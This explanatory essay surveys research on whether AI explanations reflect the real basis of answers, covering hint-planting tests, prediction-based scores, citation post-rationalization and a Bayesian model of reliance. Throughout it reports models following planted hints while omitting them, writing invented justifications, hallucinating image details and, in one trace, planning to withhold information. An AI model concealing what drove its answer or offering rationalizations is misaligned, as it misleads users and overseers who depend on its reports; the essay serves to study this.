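# When to rely on an AI's explanation that may not reflect the real basis of its answer

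## How can an AI give a convincing reason that is not its real one?

Many AI systems give a reason along with their answer. A program that screens loan applications may list the figures that counted most, and a chatbot that answers a medical question often adds a paragraph of justification. An *explanation* is whatever a system offers as the reason for its answer. The answer's *true basis* is the set of factors that caused the model to give it. An explanation can name quite different factors and still read well, so users have to decide how far a good-looking reason should raise their trust in the answer and how far a strange-looking one should lower it.

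Suppose a hospital uses a system that takes a chest X-ray and returns a diagnosis. For one patient, it returns "pneumonia" and outlines a cloudy patch in the lung. Doctors look for such patches when they suspect pneumonia, so the outline looks like a convincing explanation. But the system based its answer on a small mark that portable scanners leave in the corner of the image, and the patch had no effect. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients have pneumonia more often than others, so the system learned during training to associate the mark with pneumonia.

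Something close to this has happened. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The team then built training sets that differed only in how far apart the two pneumonia rates were. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a sick patient's image above a healthy one's, with 0.5 being chance. With equal rates, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals but 0.641 on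 the third, because much of what it had learned was where the picture came from. The portable scanner example is more speculative. Zech and colleagues found text marking portable scans on some images and warned that a pneumonia model could learn to use such scans as a cue, but they did not observe a model doing so.

### Right, plausible, faithful

One can ask whether the patient has pneumonia, whether a doctor would find the cloudy patch a convincing reason, and whether the patch caused the answer. These are separate matters. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person who reads it, whether or not it is accurate. It is *faithful* if it accurately reports the true basis of the answer, whether or not the answer is right. A *rationalization* is a justification that did not produce the answer it supports. Small changes to the X-ray case give most of the combinations:

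| What the patient has | What the system reacted to | What it points to | Answer "pneumonia" | Plausible? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | Scanner mark | Cloudy patch | Right | Yes | No |
| An old scar | Scanner mark | Cloudy patch | Wrong | Yes | No |
| An old scar | Cloudy patch | Cloudy patch | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| An old scar | Scanner mark | Scanner mark | Wrong | No | Yes |
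| Pneumonia | Scanner mark | Scanner mark | Right | No | Yes |

Whenever the outline sits on the patch, the doctor sees the same screen, whether the explanation rationalizes a right answer, rationalizes a wrong one, or accurately reports how the system made an ordinary mistake. People tend to forget the last case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can get an answer wrong and still give a faithful account of how it got there. Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters to a user who only wants the right answer, but the disagreement makes sense only if faithfulness and correctness are treated as separate properties.

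The standard reference for distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They credit the distinction to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Herman, and trace the term "faithful interpretability" back to 1985. They object that researchers keep conflating the two, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

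They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A reader's approval measures how plausible the explanation is, not how faithful. They add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

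### What readers take an explanation to mean

Readers take *highlighted features*, such as the outline on the X-ray or coloured words in a text, to mean that those parts of the input influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual way to test this, which is to delete the highlighted parts and see whether the answer changes.

A highlight can be faithful by the usual definition and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems made of two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. The highlight counts as faithful because the predictor has nothing else to go on. In their invented example, a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the writer is "disappointed" only by how short it is. The selector may in effect reach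 its verdict from the word "Iran" and then pass along "disappointed", from which the predictor reaches the same verdict. The reader sees a sensible highlight and never learns about "Iran". The selector could also encode its verdict in the pattern of the highlighting, for instance by marking words near the start for one verdict and near the end for the other. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess the systems' decisions from the pattern alone, without the words, it did better than chance, guessing correctly 69% of the time on one set of film reviews, where chance was 50%. This shows that the pattern contained information about the decisions, though not that the predictor used it.

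When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it produces a *written rationale*. This sounds like a person's explanation, so readers take it as a report of the considerations that led to the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) also describes rationales that include a prediction about the model, for example that its verdict on a film review would have been positive if the review had called the film "great" instead of "boring". A user can test that prediction by changing the word and asking again.

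A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes before its final answer. Because it includes false starts and corrections, it seems to show the reasoning process itself rather than a later account of it. Many products display only a summary of the trace, so the user depends both on the trace matching the model's computation and on the summary including whichever step decided the answer.

*Cited sources* suggest both that they support the answer and that the model got the answer from them. The user can check the support by opening the source, but it is harder to tell where the answer came from, because a model may answer from its training and attach a document that happens to agree.

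### Why language models produce rationalizations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text so far. When a user asks for the reason behind an answer, the model does the same thing with text that now includes the question, the answer and the request. No separate component looks up what happened inside the network when it produced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt such explanations mainly because the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, with no information about the process itself. The model can, however, draw on a vast supply of explanations that people have written.

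Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers followed the activity inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total and the other to work out the last digit, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation was convincing, but the model had not used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do sums without those explanations as a guide.

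The same work also includes a case in which the model's written steps matched its internal ones. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found activity representing the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily compute, they found no sign of the calculation it described. If they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to steps that would lead there. The evidence for the square root calculation is firmer than the evidence that no cosine calculation took place, because the tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and could have missed it.

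With models that accept images, an experimenter can remove the supposed basis for an answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. In a further experiment, four such models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy across six standard tests without images, so they were often right while giving reasons based on images they had not been given. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average using only the wording and structure of the questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

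Accuracy fell when the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the imaginary description may help produce the answer, but it is still a false report of what was in the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that eliminated these descriptions for blank images, though not for real images of the wrong subject. The method also caused some refusals when the image was fine.

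A reasoning trace may also fail to explain a model's answer, even though the model writes the trace first and it improves the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the answer depends on the trace but argues that this doesn't make the trace an explanation. It compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard in ten-second rounds. The person can add one word per round, and their memory resets after each one. What they write has to be enough to carry on from, but it doesn't have to record the mental work of each round, and it could be in a private code.

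Levy and colleagues' second illustration uses the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which a formula computes each term from the earlier ones. A program needs the earlier terms to compute 42, but the printed terms do not reveal the formula. A variant could add 10 to every number it prints and subtract it again before use. It would work just as well, but its printed terms (11, 11, 12, 15, 24) would mislead anyone who took them at face value. The example shows that a reasoning trace could work this way, but not that traces usually do. Levy and colleagues then say without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, and the square-root case suggests that this is too strong.

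Developers commonly train a model by having people rate its outputs and then adjusting it towards the ones they rate highly, a practice that Agarwal and colleagues list among the sources of plausible explanations. Raters do not see the true basis of an answer, so they can reward a reason for being clear and sensible but not for being faithful. Agreeing with the user also pleases raters, and a model with this habit is more likely to give a reason the user already believes. Where developers reward only the final answer, as they do for some reasoning models, the reasoning trace can contain anything that helps to reach it.

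A model may still be able to report on itself in some cases. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) in which models were trained to give certain features randomly chosen weights in a decision, and then reported those weights accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) presents evidence that when a model is trained to explain its own behaviour, its explanations can change to match as that behaviour changes, even though the explanations it learned from stay the same.

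Singh and colleagues are nonetheless sceptical of the stronger claims. Earlier work had found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four other models and added a condition with an odd prompt but unaltered internal activity. The models often reported tampering anyway, which looks more like a response to anything unusual than inspection of their own states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and reports that models which used planted hints mentioned doing so in only a minority of their traces. The safest reading is that a model may have some access to the causes of its answers, but a user can't count on this in any given case.

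People can also give convincing reasons that are not their real ones. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and that they explain those choices using context and general beliefs about what causes them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts this argument and qualifies it with later experiments, in which misleading feedback distorted people's reports more when their internal evidence was weak. People seem to combine real information about themselves with inference, and they can be very confident even when the resulting explanation is wrong.

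### Relying on the answer

*Reliance* means acting on the AI's answer, which is different from saying that one trusts the system. A doctor may say in a survey that she distrusts the X-ray system and still prescribe antibiotics based on its answer. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting answers only when the available information warrants it.

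Relying on an answer can be appropriate even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the system is correct on 95 of every 100 images like this one and the doctor has no sign that this image is unusual. Accepting the answer is then reasonable, even in the five cases where it turns out wrong. Some studies instead judge reliance by whether the answer proved right, and would count those five cases as over-reliance. Explanations can lead the doctor to rely on the system too much or too little. An outline around the cloudy patch may persuade her to treat a patient who has only an old scar. If the system faithfully points to the scanner mark instead, she will probably dismiss the diagnosis, and some of the patients she sends home will have pneumonia.

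## How often do AI explanations misstate what drove the answer?

Researchers can rarely find the true basis of an answer by looking inside a large neural network, so they mostly test explanations against the model's behaviour. In one kind of test, they plant an influence on the answer, so that they know part of its true basis, and check whether the explanation mentions it. In another, they check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer when the question changes slightly. Most of the discouraging results come from tests with planted influences, while most of the encouraging ones come from prediction tests.

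### Planting a hint

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a question, usually multiple choice, and records its answer, say D. The researcher then asks again with a clue pointing to C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model still answers D, the researcher excludes the question, because there was no influence to report. If the model switches to C, the clue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the clue.

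Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted option on 200 of them, and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 explanations. Its score is 25%. The score leaves out the 800 questions on which the model didn't switch, so it doesn't mean that 75% of all the model's explanations are unfaithful.

A model may also change its answer at random and happen to match the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, limits this by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely. Its hints are always wrong, and it uses only questions that the model answered correctly without them. A second language model then checks whether each reasoning trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

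In the best-known test, published in April 2025, Anthropic adapted a method from 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues to study two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more troubling hints, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity.

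In another experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish, and a reader who hadn't seen the hint would think that argument was the reason for the model's answer.

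Anthropic also tried to raise the scores by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, where written reasoning is more useful. Scores rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The company acknowledged the limits of these findings. Real users seldom include an answer key with a multiple-choice quiz, and the questions were easy enough that the models did not need to reason in writing. On a harder task, a model may be unable to reach its answer without writing down what the answer depends on.

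### Repeating the test on other models

Not every model scores this low. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate was also higher when the hint was a professor's opinion (53.9%) than when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier (35.5%).

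Faithfulness scores also depend on the scoring method. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A program that searched for set phrases counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding language models to catch what the program had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet, counted a mention only if the hint played a meaningful part in the reasoning, which gave 69.7%. For one model, the scores differed by 30.6 percentage points. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of faithfulness. For example, a trace that mentions the professor's view in passing but argues for the answer on other grounds is faithful only by a loose standard.

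By late 2025, the test seemed to be running out of answers to score. It can only score answers that a hint influenced, and a model that no longer follows hints produces none. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

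In a 2026 replication, all thirty models tested still followed some wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than the models in Anthropic's original test. The replication also separated right hints from wrong ones. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong, typically by 34 percentage points.

Part of that gap may arise because a model that failed a question the first time can get it right on a second attempt without using the hint, which leaves no influence to report. When the replication dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without any hint, the typical gap shrank to 19 points, but it remained for all thirty models. Young describes an even larger difference in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If these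 results are sound, unreported influences are especially common when the answer is right, so finding one doesn't by itself suggest that the answer is wrong.

The replication could not reproduce the original figures for R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had found, and nobody has explained why. A recent judge model also rated R1's traces as much more faithful, while an older judge gave a figure close to the original 39%. I would therefore treat 25% and 39% as results for two early-2025 models under one marking rule, not as estimates for AI in general.

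### What the visible answer leaves out

These scores come from reading the whole reasoning trace, but many users see only a summary or the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same 12 models and nearly the same set of influenced answers to compare the trace with the answer that a user would see. All the hints pointed to wrong options. The 10,506 cases divided as follows:

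| Hint words in the trace? | Hint words in the visible answer? | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the trace contained a sign of the hint but the visible answer did not. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The 55.4% is a rough figure because Young searched for mentions of the hints using short lists of keywords, such as "professor" or "expert" for a professor's opinion and "metadata", "source" or "tagged" for an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young points out that this misses paraphrases. It can also count false mentions, because a model may write "source" or "pattern" without referring to the hint, and this is much more likely in a trace thousands of words long than in a short answer.

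It also combines cases where the user sees a misleading explanation with cases where the user sees no explanation. In the models with the highest rates, the visible answer was most often just a letter. One model worked through an anatomy question, concluded that A was correct, noted that the answer key said C, and answered "C". A user who sees only that letter can be misled by the answer, but not by an explanation.

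Less often, the visible answer gave a reason that never appeared in the trace. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 received a hint that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on a urinary catheter. Its trace included the fact that high blood sugar encourages bacterial growth, which supported a different option. But its visible answer defended the hinted option with a detailed mechanism, in which diabetics produce more urine and this dilutes the minerals. R1 was one of the more open models in the study, with a rate of 23.7%, so a good average does not rule out an invented reason in a particular answer.

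Young suspects that training causes most of the gap, because developers often reward models for a correct final answer but not for including their reasoning in it. In a few traces, the omission looks more deliberate. One from GPT-OSS-120B includes a plan not to state that an option was false "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as direct evidence of concealment, although a model might produce the same words when tidying up its answer.

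### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation reveals about how a model reaches its answers, whereas a hint test checks for one omission. Suppose a model classifies a patient as having heart disease and explains why. An observer then reads a second patient's record, which differs slightly from the first, and predicts the model's answer. If the explanation gives the model's real criteria, reading it should make the prediction more accurate.

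The observer makes each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. In both cases, the observer knows the original question and the model's answer to it. Mayne and colleagues call their score the *normalized simulatability gain*:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer predicts 700 of 1,000 altered cases correctly without explanations and 775 with them. The explanations added 75 correct predictions out of a possible 300, so the gain is 75 ÷ 300, or 25%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, zero would mean they didn't help, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

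The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases. The cases covered medical diagnosis, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Most altered cases were real records that differed from the original in one or two features, which avoids the odd combinations that editing a record by hand can create. Five other language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

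Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", the team's term for those that led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 15% for the smallest models and around 7% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Both choices killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

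The average gain varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In the income task, changing education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing sex, race or age did not. The models mostly seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the factors most relevant to the task, rather than hiding socially awkward reasons.

To test whether these gains show that models know their own reasons, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes did nearly as well. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the other model's. An outside model can only propose a sensible reason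 for the answer, so most of the predictive value seems to come from sensible reasons, and little from any special access to the true basis.

Language models acting as observers may also benefit more from an explanation than people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same study, strong AI judges improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30.

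The results depended on how the researchers altered the question. People improved most, by 6 points, when the researchers added background facts, but declined slightly on one set of questions written by a language model. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. With so few participants, the small differences between question types are uncertain.

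One way to test a model's explanation is to have the model predict what change to the input would alter its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it just enough to change their own verdict, and then classify the edited version. If the verdict changed, the model had correctly identified something its decision depended on. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Asking a model to name its key reasons before editing made its explanations more plausible but less faithful, because the edits matched human judgements of the relevant evidence more closely but were less likely to change the verdict.

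### Whether the model used the sources it cites

Many chatbots search for documents and then write an answer with citations. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the assumption that a cited document influenced the statement is critical but unverified. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may take "Berlin" from its training and cite a document that contains the same answer but didn't influence it.

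Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term *post-rationalization* for citing a document that was not used to produce the answer. Systems that write the answer first and then look for supporting documents always do this. To see whether systems that read the documents first also do it, the team tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from documents. They copied a few words of each answer into a document that the model had not cited for that statement, and then asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the added words. In cases where the original statement reappeared, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited.

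In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with stricter scoring. They counted a citation only if it was attached to the same claim as before, and checked how often the model cited the document without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

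The citation followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set with passages from the wider web. The gap between these rates and 57% does not show that citations have improved, because the two studies used different models and scoring rules. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web passages.

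Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of these results. The model was instructed to answer from the documents, and once the words are in the document, it does contain at least part of the claim. Citing it could therefore be a clumsy way of following instructions. They did not examine individual cases to see how often this reading fits. The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but it can't establish where the model got the answer.

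### What a user can infer

The rate varies by system. Scores on the hint test range from a quarter to nine-tenths depending on the model, and they also vary with the type of hint and the judge. A figure for one product is therefore weak evidence about another product, or about the next version of the same one.

Even a reliable score would not be enough to estimate how many everyday explanations omit something important, because that also depends on how often such influences sway answers. Suppose a model mentions a certain kind of cue in a quarter of the cases where the cue decides its answer. If the cue decides 10 answers in 100, then 7 or 8 in 100 have an unreported cause. If it decides 40 in 100, then 30 do. Researchers add the hints themselves, so their tests do not measure how common comparable cues are in ordinary use.

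Both tests would also be unreliable for the X-ray system that reacts to a scanner mark but outlines a cloudy patch. A hint test detects only influences that testers plant, so it would miss a mark they hadn't noticed. The prediction test could even give the false explanation a good score. If most patients with the mark also have a patch, an observer who believes the outline will usually predict the system's answers correctly. The error would show up only in cases with a mark but no patch, or a patch but no mark.

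A user can reasonably treat an explanation as a rough guide to how the model would handle similar cases, but not as a complete list of what influenced the answer. This limit matters most when the user has supplied a possible influence, for example by telling a chatbot which answer they favour. If the chatbot agrees and gives other reasons, its failure to mention the user's opinion is only weak evidence that the opinion made no difference.

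## When is a plausible explanation evidence that the answer is right?

A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. If a chatbot writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, they can't help a reader tell which answers are right. This is true whether or not the explanations are faithful, so a low score on a hint test doesn't determine how much a user should trust an answer. The user also needs to consider how often the system is right and how serious a mistake would be.

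### Working out whether to act

Suppose the X-ray system answers "pneumonia", and the doctor can either start treatment at once or ask a radiologist to look at the image first. Treating at once is better if the answer is right and worse if it is wrong. Count asking the radiologist as zero, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Treating at once then has an expected value of:

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

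Relying on the answer has a positive expected value when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than loss ÷ (loss + gain). This value is the *reliance threshold*. Suppose, hypothetically, that treating at once gains 1 unit when the answer is right and loses 3 when it is wrong. The threshold is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If a wrong answer loses 9 units instead, the threshold rises to 0.90.

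The *base rate* is how often the system is right on images of this kind, before anyone reads an explanation. If it is right 80% of the time, which is above the 75% threshold for treatment, the doctor should treat the patient even if she never sees the outline.

The effect of an explanation is easiest to calculate with odds. A base rate of 0.80 means 80 right answers for every 20 wrong ones, which gives odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

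odds after reading = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how often a sign appears with right answers, divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. Multiplying the prior odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the new odds. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose faithful explanations look good for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The 60% is high because a system can be wrong for a plausible reason, such as taking an old scar for an infection. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls such cases "plausible but wrong" and argues that they are one reason explanations so rarely expose errors. A good-looking explanation has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, and the probability from 0.80 to 0.857. A poor-looking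 one has a ratio of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1 and the probability to 0.50.

Now suppose rationalizations look good for 90% of answers, right or wrong, because the system can always find a cloudy patch to outline. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so they leave the probability at 0.80. If the doctor can't tell which kind she is reading, she has to use the mixture:

| Share of explanations that are faithful | Probability right after a good-looking one | Probability right after a poor-looking one | Value of reading them, per case |
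| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.857 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Half | 0.828 | 0.615 | 0.07 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last column compares a doctor who uses the explanations with one who treats every patient the system flags. When all the explanations are faithful, 16 of every 100 cases have poor-looking explanations, and the system's answer is right in 8 of those and wrong in 8. Sending those 16 to the radiologist gives up 8 gains of 1 unit and avoids 8 losses of 3, for a net benefit of 16 units, or 0.16 per case. When half the explanations are faithful, the poor-looking ones come with 8 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the benefit falls to 7 units. When none are faithful, the poor-looking ones come with 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Acting on them would then produce a net loss of 2 units, so the doctor does better to ignore them.

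In this example, a good-looking explanation never changes what the doctor does, because she would have treated the patient at 0.80 and still treats at 0.857. Only a poor-looking explanation can change her decision, so faithfulness helps her by allowing an explanation to look poor when the answer is wrong. A poor-looking explanation brings the probability below 0.75 as soon as more than one explanation in nine is faithful.

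Here, how strongly a plausible explanation suggests that the answer is right depends only on the explanations given for wrong answers. The faithfulness of the explanations for right answers makes no difference, because those look good 90% of the time either way. An average faithfulness score combines the two groups, so it can't show how faithful the explanations for wrong answers are.

A good-looking explanation can matter when the base rate is lower. If the base rate is 0.70, the doctor shouldn't treat on the system's answer alone. A good-looking explanation raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.78 if all explanations are faithful, which is enough to treat, but only to 0.74 if half are, which is not. If the base rate is 0.80 but a mistake means a loss of 9 units, the doctor should consult the radiologist whatever the explanation looks like, because she needs a probability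 of 0.90 to treat and even the best explanation raises it only to 0.857.

Faithfulness affects these calculations only through the likelihood ratio. Faithful explanations wouldn't help the doctor if they looked equally good for right and wrong answers. Even a rationalization could be useful if good arguments were harder to construct for false answers than for true ones, as in mathematics, where a reader can also check the argument directly. An explanation also has to be more than unexpected to count as "poor-looking", since a system may cite reasonable evidence that the doctor wouldn't have chosen.

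### When someone has picked the best argument

The example assumes that the doctor sees whatever explanation the system produces. In practice, a developer may have the system write several explanations and display the clearest one. Training on human ratings has a similar effect, because it makes the system produce more of the kinds of explanation that raters liked.

Showing only the best of several arguments can remove most of an argument's value as evidence. Suppose a single argument looks good for 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the system writes ten independent arguments and shows the best, the chance that none looks good is 0.4^10, about 0.0001, for a right answer and 0.8^10, about 0.107, for a wrong one. The reader therefore sees a good-looking argument for 99.99% of right answers and 89.3% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about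 1.12, even though the argument shown may be identical to one that a single attempt would have produced.

A reader who sees only the best of the ten arguments can't tell whether six of them looked good or only two. Seeing all ten would give a likelihood ratio of about 46 to 1 if six looked good, and about 1 to 28 if only two did.

A poor-looking argument is much stronger evidence that the answer is wrong when it is the best of ten, because all ten attempts failed to produce a good one. But readers rarely see a poor argument after this selection. With the X-ray example's base rate and costs, the value of reading falls from 0.16 per case with one argument to about 0.06 with the best of ten and practically zero with the best of fifty.

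A reader who doesn't know about the selection will make a worse mistake. Starting from a base rate of 80%, she multiplies the odds by 3 and believes the answer has a 92% chance of being right, when the true figure is 82%. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, draw this distinction in a model of software that shows a person a few facts about a case. Their "naive" reader takes each fact at face value, while their "sophisticated" reader also considers why the software chose it. They prove that a selection method ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones.

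Economists have long studied the same problem in salespeople. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to bring. In the standard model of disclosure, a seller can't lie but can keep quiet, and buyers know that the seller has the information, so they should treat silence as bad news. Sellers with fairly good products disclose so that buyers don't mistake their products for the worst ones. Sellers with slightly worse products then do the same, until almost everyone discloses.

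A user can apply some of this suspicion to AI systems. If a system normally displays a confidence score and one answer comes without it, the user has reason to be cautious. But the argument holds only if someone can verify the statements and the reader knows what the other side is holding back. A chatbot can make false statements, and its users seldom know how many other arguments it could have written.

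Even a fully informed and rational reader can be less protected than she seems. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011, to chatbots. In their best-known example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A thorough investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each "guilty" report has an even chance of being right, so the judge convicts all 60.

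The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and makes no error of reasoning. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number she would have got right by acquitting everyone without reading the reports. The reports provide just enough evidence to bring her to her threshold for convicting, and only the prosecutor benefits. A company that refined its explanations to make users accept answers more often could end up with a similar result, even if nobody there meant to mislead.

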